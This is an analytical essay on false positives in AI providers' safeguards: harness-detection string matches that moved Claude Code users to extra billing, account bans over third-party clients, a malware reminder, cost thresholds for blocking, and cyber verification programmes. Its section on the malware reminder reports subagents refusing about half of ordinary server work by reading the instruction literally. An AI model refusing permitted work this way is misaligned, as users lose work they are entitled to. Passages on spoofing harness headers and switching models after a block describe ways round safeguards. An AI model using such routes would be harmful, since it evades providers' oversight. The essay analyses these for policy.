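In the incidents below, the suspected trigger was the client software or something that looked like a sign of it. The provider's staff confirmed this in a few cases, whereas users who complain about content filters can usually only guess which words caused a block. Most of the incidents involve abuse filters, which suspend accounts, or harness checks, which decide whether a subscription covers a request. Both rely on indirect signs, such as a client's name, traffic volume or a phrase in the prompt, that can also appear in legitimate work.

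### The January bans

A Claude subscription has a flat monthly price, while the API charges for each token. A month of heavy Claude Code use could cost more than $1,000 through the API, according to a Hacker News user quoted by VentureBeat, but the Max subscription cost $200. Third-party harnesses such as OpenCode gave subscribers the same discount outside Claude Code. These harnesses signed in with the user's Claude account and sent headers (labels attached to each request) that identified them as Claude Code.

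In January 2026 Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, announced that Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". Shihipar acknowledged that abuse filters had also automatically banned some accounts, an error that Anthropic was reversing. The company had meant to block the harnesses, not ban their users. The harness check could therefore correctly block an OpenCode user whom the abuse filter wrongly banned. That user had broken a commercial rule but may have done nothing else to justify a ban.

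Shihipar said unauthorised harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and users then blamed the model. Many developers thought the real reason was cost. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients* defends the decision on that basis, estimating that the Max plan makes tokens about five times cheaper and that anyone who reaches its limits almost certainly costs Anthropic money. Users of third-party harnesses often reached those limits, for instance by running an agent in a loop overnight. Both explanations could be true, and Anthropic cited capacity three months later.

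The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson called the block "very customer hostile". A developer known as banteg thought it was the gentlest response possible, "just a polite message" instead of a ban or a retroactive bill, though that was true only for users who got the message and kept their accounts.

A commenter in a later Hacker News thread said Anthropic's terms allowed other clients only with an API key, which would support Anthropic's position. But a subscriber may not know what headers a harness sends, and a ban may not explain what triggered it. Another commenter in the thread said Anthropic had suspended their week-old, unused account and denied the appeal without explanation. The user could only guess that the cause was signing up through a VPN at a conference. That case didn't involve a harness, but someone banned for using OpenCode could have had just as much trouble working out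 why.

xAI's staff lost access to Claude in Cursor at about the same time. VentureBeat's sources described this as a separate decision to enforce Anthropic's rule against using its services to build competing products. It depended on who the customers were rather than on how their client behaved.

### Bans after use of Anthropic's own GitHub Action

Using official software doesn't necessarily protect an account. Anthropic offers a GitHub Action, an automation that runs on GitHub's servers and lets developers call Claude in pull request comments. In *False-positive bans when using Claude Code Action for intensive PR review loops*, ffigueroa reports losing two accounts soon after turning the Action on.

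The Action can create a loop in which Claude reviews the code, the developer replies "@claude please fix the issues", Claude commits a fix, and the new commit starts another review. Several rounds can run within minutes, all from GitHub's IP addresses. Much of this activity was automated by a feature that Anthropic had built for the purpose, and ffigueroa suspects that an abuse filter mistook it for a bot.

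ffigueroa used a third account for the same work without the Action, and Anthropic had not banned it at the time of the report. This is weak evidence that the Action was responsible. If two of the three accounts were going to be banned for some unrelated reason, there was a one in three chance that they would be the two with the Action. Opening a new account after a ban could also look suspicious in itself.

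Other users have drawn different conclusions from similar patterns. One Hacker News commenter lost three accounts, kept a fourth that used a different payment card, and blamed the card. Either ffigueroa or the commenter could be right, but only Anthropic could check. If ffigueroa is right, that case is a clearer false positive than the January bans, because ffigueroa had also followed the rules about clients.

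### Google's Antigravity bans

From mid-February 2026, subscribers who had connected OpenClaw or OpenCode to Google's Antigravity coding tool began getting error 403, which means the server refuses access. According to VentureBeat, Google DeepMind engineer Varun Mohan wrote that a massive increase in "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other users, and that Google had needed a quick way to shut these accounts off. Mohan accepted that some of the users hadn't known they were breaking the terms, and promised them a way to regain access.

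The word "malicious" was confusing because the problem was mainly one of capacity. Google complained that people were using Antigravity's sign-in to get Gemini tokens for other companies' software. Business Today (2026) reported that the alleged uses involved "harmful, abusive, or unauthorised activities", which could easily suggest malware or fraud.

PiunikaWeb (2026) reports a further explanation from Google's side, that proxy traffic had exceeded 90% in many cases. If this figure is the share of an account's requests that came from outside tools, it is good evidence that the account was using such a tool, but not that it was using much capacity. An account that sent only ten requests, all through OpenClaw, would have a share of 100%.

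Several users who complained on Google's forum describe light or accidental use. In *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, one user had connected OpenClaw "just to try it out". In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, another says OpenClaw had silently fallen back to the Antigravity sign-in, and a third blames a ban on an editor extension that tracked the remaining quota. A quota tracker presumably adds very little load, but it may still have broken Google's terms, which the same thread quotes as forbidding third-party software from accessing the service. These bans could therefore be correct under the rule and still fall on people who weren't engaged in the heavy use Google wanted to stop.

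The terms give "using OpenClaw with Antigravity OAuth" as an example of a violation. OAuth is a sign-in method that gives a program a token instead of the user's password. OpenClaw took that name only at the end of January 2026, so the example had been in the terms for at most a few weeks when the bans began. The general prohibition on outside software may be older. Subscribers disagreed about whether it covered the sign-in for Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line tool. *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access* quotes a later announcement in which Google said that it did.

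Users also dispute how much Google shut off. Mohan said that only access to Antigravity was affected, and Google DeepMind repeated this to VentureBeat. But PiunikaWeb describes an email telling one user that their whole Google account was disabled. The email cited a policy violation without mentioning OpenClaw, so the cause could have been something else. Another user says that testing OpenClaw in a virtual machine led Google to freeze all their cloud projects, including backups.

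*Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)* argues that Google should have slowed these accounts down instead of banning them. Antigravity already had five-hour and weekly limits, and error 429, which tells a client that it has sent too many requests, would have protected capacity without locking anyone out. This is a strong argument against banning people without warning, but a weaker one for letting any harness use the whole quota, because flat-rate plans usually depend on most subscribers using less than their limit. The post also says that Anthropic and OpenAI don't ban subscribers for using OpenClaw. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said in February that Anthropic contacted him about problems while "Google just... bans?"

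Google later announced an automated unban for all affected accounts. Some people regained access after about two weeks, while others reported still being locked out a month later. The unban covered users whether or not they had broken the rule, so it doesn't show how many bans were mistakes. Enforcement continued afterward, and *Request for Account Review* describes a user who lost access in mid-April after testing OpenCode.

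### The April subscription change

On 4 April 2026, Anthropic's subscriptions stopped covering use through third-party harnesses, starting with OpenClaw, according to an email to subscribers reproduced in *Tell HN*. Subscribers could still use these tools through their Claude accounts, but had to pay for "extra usage", which Anthropic bills separately by usage. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, announced the change on X late the evening before, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. Anthropic softened the change with a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

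Cherny said that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers who used its own products and API. In its email, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), the company gave the same reason, an "outsized strain on our systems".

The change could also make false positives harder to notice. When Anthropic blocked harnesses in January, a legitimate user misidentified by the check would have noticed that Claude had stopped working. After 4 April, the same mistake could put the request on a separate bill while Claude kept working normally.

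### "HERMES.md" in a commit message

This happened within three weeks. On 25 April a GitHub user called sasha-id reported that Claude Code had used $200.98 of extra usage while 86% of the weekly quota on a Max plan remained. The account in Arthur, in *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision*, describes how sasha-id found the cause by copying the project and testing its commit messages (the notes that developers attach to each saved set of changes) until only one phrase was left. The results were unusually clear:

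| What the test repository contained | Result |
|---|---|
| Commit message "add HERMES.md" | Moved to extra usage |
| Commit message "add hermes.md" | Normal |
| Commit message "add HERMES.txt" | Normal |
| Commit message "add AGENTS.md" | Normal |
| A file named HERMES.md, with a different commit message | Normal |

In the test, the user's prompt was only "say hello". The repository was new and only one detail changed at a time, so the test is much better evidence than most complaints about filters. The system also reacted differently to "HERMES.md" and "hermes.md", which suggests that it was looking for an exact string. A classifier that judged meaning would probably have treated the two alike.

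The phrase reached Anthropic because Claude Code reads the state of the repository, including recent commit messages, and puts it into the system prompt. Hermes is an agent like OpenClaw, so "HERMES.md" may have seemed a good sign that a request came from a third-party harness. But a system prompt from Claude Code could contain the same text if a developer had written it in a commit message. Arthur points out that matching the string doesn't show which of these two sources it came from.

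Anthropic confirmed the main parts of this explanation. A Hacker News reply to trq_, Shihipar's account, quotes the company as blaming "the 3rd party harness detection" and how it pulled git status into the system prompt. Anthropic does not seem to have published the exact rule, so the string match remains an inference from the tests. Cherny marked the problem as fixed on GitHub.

Users probably saw different results depending on their account settings. Those with extra usage available would be charged and could keep working without noticing. Others would get the error "You're out of extra usage", which was misleading because they still had plenty of ordinary quota. Neither outcome pointed to a commit message, so most people would not have thought to check one.

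Anthropic first made matters worse by replying through support that it was "unable to issue compensation for degraded service or technical errors" that caused incorrect billing. Shihipar later promised everyone affected a full refund, plus usage credits equal to a month's subscription. He said the support process wasn't set up to pass a complex bug like this to engineers. According to Arthur, the refunds came days later, after the complaint had spread widely. Shihipar said the team had been working on the problem since it surfaced. Anthropic was still emailing affected users at that point, and the number of people it overcharged is unknown.

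Many commenters asked why the system had switched the billing instead of returning an error. One suggested that warning people could have helped them get around the check. That might justify keeping the rule secret, but not charging people based on it. Refusing the request would have delayed a legitimate user, but they would have known that something was wrong.

### "OpenClaw" in a commit message

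On 30 April the developer Theo Browne reported a similar problem with the word "OpenClaw". Arthur describes a test in which a user created an empty repository, added a commit message containing `"schema": "openclaw.inbound_meta.v1"`, and sent Claude Code the prompt "hi". The session disconnected immediately and the usage meter jumped to 100%. Another user was charged $0.20 in extra usage for a single "hi", but several others could not reproduce the problem.

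The $0.20 charge fits the explanation for HERMES.md, but the jump to 100% does not, because a request billed separately shouldn't use up the ordinary quota. There may have been a second fault, or the meter may have been wrong. The failed attempts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic could have been testing the rule on some accounts or have withdrawn it before those users tried, and some users may have been charged without noticing.

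The test doesn't show that the word "OpenClaw" was enough on its own. The longer string looks like a label that OpenClaw attaches to its own messages, so it would be a more sensible sign of the harness than the bare name. One user had managed an OpenClaw installation with Claude Code for weeks without seeing a problem. The reports of refusals and charges after only a mention in chat are less well supported than the commit test, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed any of them.

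Some users also found it suspicious that Claude denied knowing what OpenClaw was. A simpler explanation is that the name may have been too new to be in the models' training data.

### When the official client runs inside another tool

A harness check is harder to get right when the rule is unclear. OpenClaw could use a Claude subscription either by taking the user's sign-in token and contacting Anthropic directly, or by starting the official Claude Code program and passing it instructions through its command-line mode. In the second case, the requests come from Claude Code, but another harness, OpenClaw, decides what they contain and when to send them.

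Steinberger, posting on Hacker News as steipete, said Cherny had publicly allowed the command-line method. OpenClaw had then turned off features that used too many tokens when it ran this way, such as its regular "heartbeat". But Anthropic still blocked parts of OpenClaw's system prompt, so the method was unreliable even though it was allowed in theory. Steinberger thought Anthropic had changed its classifier because people kept getting around it.

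If Steinberger understood Cherny correctly, these blocks were false positives under Anthropic's own rule. Others in the thread thought Anthropic allowed OpenClaw only with separate billing. On that reading, the filter was right to identify OpenClaw, and a block would have been a mistake only if the use was billed separately. One commenter compared Anthropic to a taxi company whose subscribers start sending empty cars on errands. Any precise rule would invite people to look for a way around it, but honest customers can't tell what they have paid for if the rule is vague.

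The check may also have flagged people who weren't using a third-party harness. In the discussion of Peter Steinberger's post, a user who ran the official Claude Code in temporary virtual machines reported getting the message "Third-party apps now draw from extra usage, not plan limits". This user used the same command-line mode as OpenClaw, so the check may have treated the mode, or the pattern of short automated sessions, as a sign of an outside tool. This is a guess based on one report.

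Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that Anthropic brought third-party harnesses back to its paid plans in May, with a separate monthly credit. A request wrongly identified as coming from such a harness might then use up some of that credit before it cost the user any money. But Anthropic still needed a way to tell which requests to count against the credit.

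### A malware warning attached to every file

Arthur counts a third problem from April as the same kind of bug, although it involved safety instructions, not billing. Claude Code added a reminder to the result whenever the agent read or searched a file. The reminder contained an instruction to consider whether the file was malware, followed by "you MUST refuse to improve or augment the code". Whoever wrote this presumably meant the refusal to apply only to malware, but the wording didn't include that limit.

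On 16 April the GitHub user jeremyjpj0916 reported that subagents running Opus 4.7 had refused about half of the work on an ordinary Rust server program. The main agent usually understood the reminder correctly, but the subagents had less context and tended to take it literally. One reasoned that the instruction was unconditional, so it made no difference that the code was legitimate. Anthropic had fixed an earlier version of this problem, but it returned in a later release.

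Unlike a content filter, the reminder was visible to the subagents, and they cited it when they refused. The same text was in the Claude Code program, so it did not come from the user's own settings. These facts are strong evidence that the reminder caused the refusals, although the figure of about half comes from one user's project.

Claude Code attached the reminder to every file, harmless or not, and left the model to interpret it. The HERMES.md rule, by contrast, was triggered by something in the project. Clearer wording in the reminder might have prevented most of these refusals, which better detection of third-party harnesses would not have prevented.

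## Design choices between blocking and over-refusal

A provider that blocks a harmless request hasn't necessarily set its filter badly. If the possible harm is serious enough, blocking can be the right choice even when the request is probably innocent. One way to decide is to compare expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that a particular request is harmful, *H* the cost of the harm if it goes through, and *B* the cost of blocking it if it is legitimate. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

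*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*,

or equivalently when *p* is above the threshold *B*/(*B* + *H*).

### How the threshold moves

The costs in this example are invented. A false block costs $1 if the agent only has to retry, and $500 if it ends a long session and someone has to redo the work. An ordinary harmful request does $10,000 of damage, perhaps the cost of cleaning up after a break-in at a small company. A catastrophic request does $1 billion of damage.

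| Cost of a false block | Threshold for $10,000 of harm | Threshold for $1 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| $1 (one retry) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| $500 (a lost session) | 1 in 21 | 1 in 2 million |

Suppose a tool call has a 0.1% chance of doing $10,000 of damage. An action reviewer should block it if a denial would only force one retry, but a content filter should let it through if a block would end the session. A filter tuned for chat, where a false block does little harm, will therefore be too strict for agents even if it is just as accurate on agent traffic.

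The rule is hard to apply to catastrophic harm, because no classifier can reliably distinguish a one-in-two-million chance from a one-in-20-million chance. In practice, a provider has to decide what to block by subject, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. This reasoning is dangerous because a large enough guess about harm can justify blocking anything.

*H* should include only the harm that a block would prevent. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) reports that Claude Code cut short a security check by the product engineer techtipsy, who then finished it with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. An attacker could also switch models. If nine out of ten blocked attackers would succeed with another model, a block prevents only $1,000 of the expected $10,000 in harm, and the threshold for ending a session rises from 4.8% to 33%.

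The provider doesn't bear most of the harm from filter errors. False blocks hurt users, and missed attacks mostly hurt their victims. A provider that fears a scandal may block too much, while one that fears losing customers may block too little.

### Judging the request or the account

The best argument for judging accounts is that a single request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing a product or someone planning to attack it. Other activity on the account may help tell them apart. A filter that judges each request alone also lets a person keep rewording a harmful request until one version passes, and acting against the account stops this.

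Repeated flags are strong evidence of an attacker only if they are independent. Suppose one account in 10,001 belongs to an attacker, and a classifier flags 30% of attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. Each independent flag multiplies the odds of an attacker by 30. After three flags, the odds are 27,000 to 10,000, or a 73% chance. If all three flags come from one file that the harness sent three times, they count as one flag, and the chance is only about 0.3%. A system that treats them as independent would suspend many innocent agent users.

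Judging each request separately also keeps a mistaken flag from slowing the same person's unrelated work. A provider could get much of the benefit of both separate judgments and account history by counting distinct flagged passages instead of flagged requests, and by using the history only to decide which requests to examine more closely. That would still slow down security professionals, whose honest work produces many distinct flags.

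### What to do after a flag

Providers have more options than blocking or allowing a request.

| Response | Cost to a legitimate user of an agent | What a harmful user can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the request | A halted job, and often a lost history | Nothing from this model |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Worse work, sometimes for the rest of the session | Whatever the weaker model can do |
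| Delay the reply for another check | Waiting time on each checked request | Only what the second check misses |
| Deny one action | Usually one retry | A chance to try another route |
| Pause and ask the user | Waiting until the user returns | Everything, if the user approves it |
| Suspend the account | Days without access | Nothing from that account |

A fallback reduces the cost of a false positive, but it also justifies intervening more often. In the earlier example, with $10,000 of harm and a $500 session, suppose a fallback costs a legitimate user $20 and prevents 80% of the harm. The cheapest policy is then to allow requests with less than a 0.25% chance of harm, use the fallback from 0.25% to about 19%, and stop anything above that. Without a fallback, the provider would allow requests up to 4.8% and stop the rest. The fallback spares some sessions that the provider would otherwise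 have stopped, but more users notice the filter.

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the security researcher van de Meer (2026) describes such a fallback from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 during a Claude Code session that involved no offensive security work. Van de Meer had run into the same response several times while tracing a crash in FreeBSD. Claude Code has a setting that pauses the conversation instead of switching models. This is useful because a weaker model may be fine for tidying documentation but could waste hours on a difficult bug.

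OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for API developers, calls delay an "initial, lower-consequence intervention". That is probably right for chat, but if an agent makes 300 requests and each check takes five seconds, the checks add 25 minutes. This is still much better than losing the session, provided the harness doesn't time out while waiting.

Denying one action is practical for an action reviewer but less so for a content filter, whose trigger may stay in the history.

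Asking the user whether to continue makes sense when the suspected problem is the agent's behavior rather than the user's. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes a monitor that looks for signs that an Astra model has misinterpreted its instructions, such as transferring sensitive data. The user can often read the findings and let the agent continue. This option would be useless in a malware filter, because an attacker would choose to continue.

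How much a false positive disrupts work depends on how the user reaches the model. According to OpenAI, a conversation that the monitor stops in the API can't resume, so a third-party harness that uses the API may lose a session that a Codex user could have continued with one click. Users also don't get a detailed explanation on mobile or when a request uses zero data retention (the provider doesn't store the customer's data).

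### How much to tell the user

Staying silent when a filter intervenes, as Anthropic first did with its limits on AI research in Fable 5, gives attackers less to learn from and may allow a narrower filter. But legitimate users then can't notice or report a mistake.

Providers can reveal that a filter acted without revealing what triggered it. The notice van de Meer received included the name of the model that had taken over, the category "cyber", and a statement that the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity, but not the passage that caused the flag. A user with that notice can at least stop, check the output or complain, while an attacker learns little more than that the request failed.

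Knowing which passage triggered the block would help legitimate users a lot, especially if it came from a file they had never opened. But this is also the information that would help an attacker most. A provider could disclose it only to verified users, who have more to lose from abusing it. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published terms include a commitment to do so.

Notices should also make clear whether a block counts as a violation. KIberblick reports that under Anthropic's usage policy of 12 November 2026, a real-time block is not in itself a violation. The policy also expressly doesn't prohibit security research on systems the user owns or operates. Blocking techtipsy's work was therefore an over-refusal under the policy, even if the classifier worked as Anthropic intended.

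### One threshold or verified users

With one threshold for everybody, a request gets the same treatment whoever sends it. If 10% of the people who ask an agent to test a working exploit are malicious, but only 0.5% of those who have proved their identity and profession are, then at the 4.8% threshold from the example, the provider should block the request by default but allow it from verified users. Verification changes *p* even if the classifier doesn't improve. It may also deter abuse, since the provider knows whom to hold responsible.

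It can't justify everything, because 0.5% is still far above the one-in-two-million threshold for catastrophic harm. Anthropic's programme follows similar logic and prohibits some activities at every level of access, including denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a policy proposal, argues for sorting defenders into access tiers by more than their honesty. The top tier would consist of organisations, such as makers of major operating systems, that can keep powerful tools secure and where an attack would affect many others. They would get a model with minimal safeguards, while the general public would get one that restricts dual-use security work. Under the proposal, access would widen as defenders fix existing vulnerabilities.

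The main argument for a single threshold is that a better classifier helps everyone, including people who can't or won't identify themselves. Verification can also become an excuse for leaving the public filter too strict. When OpenAI began its programme in February 2026, it said it wanted "very few users to need to join". In October, by contrast, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", although the company is still trying to reduce false positives in secure coding.

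### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Since 6 October 2026 the programme has had three tiers, which replaced a single level of access.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of permitted work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on power grids or flight systems, as tests |
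| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic says Red Team reviews currently take more than two weeks because of high demand. It reviews Specialized applications together with the US government. An organisation that applies for a higher tier can use a lower one in the meantime if it qualifies, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

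Individuals need a paid plan, a physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Organisations must also supply their registration details. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and API keys that change at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will require phishing-resistant authentication and ban long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. These measures protect against outsiders as well as dishonest applicants, because attackers may try to steal a verified account to get its looser filters.

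Anthropic warns that approved members may still encounter model refusals and classifier blocks on work that their tier allows. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't reduce false positives in other fields, such as biology.

Some blocks after approval have administrative causes. Approval covers one organisation, and a person's Claude account and API account count as separate organisations. On enterprise and API plans, an administrator must also assign access to particular users or workspaces. If an API customer exceeds its tier's user limit, all its workspaces lose the looser filters until it is back within the limit. An engineer whose agent stops halfway through an investigation could mistake any of these problems for a classifier error.

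Anthropic says users of third-party platforms can apply for Defense or Red Team Access but not Specialized Access, and only if the platform supports the programme and gives them an enrolment link. Approval normally covers security work on the applicant's own systems, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, as most coding harnesses do. Each customer therefore has to apply separately and can't rely on the harness maker's approval.

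### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers. Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches. Red is for penetration testing and exploit development, and gives organisations access to specialised cybersecurity models. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and a physical security key, and pass an identity check.

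Protection from false blocks varies by model. Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for example, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol unless the customer has Red.

Looser filters may also make little difference if the model still refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, which removes the system-level guardrails, according to the announcement. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available through Red, completed 95.0%. Nearly all of the increase in completed requests in this test therefore came from changing the model.

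The test's tasks are more offensive than the work Blue is meant for, so the result doesn't show that Blue is ineffective. The announcement gives no similar figures for malware analysis or incident response, where removing the filter could matter much more. Its statement that Blue "removes those guardrails" also seems to conflict with a help page on which OpenAI says most existing safeguards still apply.

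A third-party harness can prevent an approved user from getting the looser safeguards. For GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies the standard safeguards to any API request that doesn't explicitly select a Daybreak tier, and to every request sent through Chat Completions, one of its programming interfaces. An approved user could therefore keep getting blocked because the harness uses Chat Completions or doesn't select a tier.

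### What verification costs

Someone who does security work every week could avoid many interrupted sessions by applying for verification once, although neither company appears to have published how many false blocks its members avoid. Verification also has drawbacks, which are harder to measure than to describe.

The first is privacy. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view them, such as when reviewing an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or use them to train models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the system creates a template of the person's facial geometry to compare with the ID. The chat platform Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users objected.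 Limits on how Persona can use the data reduce the risk of misuse, but a breach would still be serious because people can't change their faces as they can a password.

Users may also have to let the provider keep their data. Anthropic requires this of most participants so that it can monitor for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. The requirement is reasonable, since a company that weakens its filters needs another way to catch abuse. But a security team may handle stolen passwords or details of unfixed flaws, and its contracts may forbid leaving copies with a supplier.

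A two-day wait for access is a much bigger problem for a company under attack than for someone planning next month's work. A penetration tester on a one-week contract might finish the job before a Red Team review ends. Applying early avoids the problem only for people who know they will need access.

Exclusion is probably the hardest drawback to fix. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. These rules may lower the risk of abuse, but they favour established companies in countries the providers trust.

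Many affected users also don't fit the programmes. Anthropic says people don't need verification for everyday secure development, and it describes Defense Access as suitable for employees who regularly do security work. A developer who checks a product for flaws once a year, or one whose database code triggers the filter by mistake, may therefore get blocked but have no clear reason to apply. Only a more accurate filter or a milder response would help these users.

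The verification process can also go wrong. OpenAI apologised for a technical fault that led it to remove Blue access from some individual accounts. It told their owners to apply again but didn't guarantee approval. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so a legitimate applicant may have no way to correct a mistake.

Anthropic has also tried giving defenders the results of a powerful model without direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities in a customer's code and returns them with suggested fixes. Customers can't prompt Mythos, so they can't ask it to write an attack. This reduces the potential for harm without verifying every user in the same way. The scanner works less well for open-ended investigations, and filters still apply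 when customers fix the code, because they do that in Claude Code with whatever models they already have.

### When one user's flags suspend an organisation

The operator of a hosted harness may send requests from thousands of customers through a single OpenAI account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the affected models if suspicious activity in that traffic passes certain thresholds. Requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation unless the operator labels each request with a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user.

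These checks apply to API models that OpenAI rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity. This group includes the specialised models but also the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated High, so the checks could affect an ordinary coding service.

An invented example shows how much the identifiers matter. Suppose that a harness has 1,000 customers, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per month of triggering a suspension by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so is

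1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If every suspension lasted seven days and covered the whole organisation, the operator's customers would lose an average of about 4,400 user-days of access per month, counting at most one suspension. If each suspension covered only the flagged customer, they would lose about seven user-days. The gap could be larger, because flags from several customers might together pass a threshold that none would have reached alone.

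These considerations apply differently when a harness runs on the user's own API key, because flags then count against that user's organisation and don't affect other people who use the same software.

OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but doesn't require them. It advises operators to create them by hashing an email address or internal user ID, which produces a string that doesn't directly reveal the original. Companies that pass requests between harnesses and providers can also forward the identifiers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that sends one identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in each provider's format, and keeps it attached if the request moves to another provider.

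A stable identifier reduces privacy because it lets the provider link all of one person's requests. That loss seems small compared with the protection it gives everyone else on the service, especially as the provider needn't learn the person's name. The consequences for an innocent person whose identifier gets flagged are a bigger concern. For cybersecurity, OpenAI says it suspends individual users only after human review and warnings. But if its general safety checks find a high-confidence violation, which at present mainly concerns biology and chemistry, OpenAI blocks the identifier from its models completely and says it can't currently unblock it, so a false positive could be permanent.

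For organisations with zero data retention, OpenAI returns the same "cyber_policy" error when it blocks a single request and when it cuts off a customer's access for days, so a harness may be unable to distinguish the two. The error can also arrive partway through a streamed answer.

OpenAI's documentation mentions two different seven-day periods. Under the cybersecurity rules, a suspension appears to last seven days, and an organisation that needs access sooner can appeal to support. Under the general rules, an organisation that continues to send risky requests usually loses access seven days after a warning email. An operator that confuses the two might think it has a week to respond when its access has already been suspended.

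An appeal is also harder for an operator than for an individual. Support asks for details such as the request ID and a description of the task, but the operator may not know what its customer was doing or whether the customer had permission. It could ask the customer, but getting a convincing answer may take a week. With good logs and identifiers, the operator would at least know whose requests to investigate.

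Trusted access doesn't solve the operator's problem, because OpenAI forbids using Daybreak for customer-facing services and directs companies that want to build them to a separate partner programme. An operator with many security professionals among its customers can expect more flags than most, but it can't use its own approval to loosen the filters for them.
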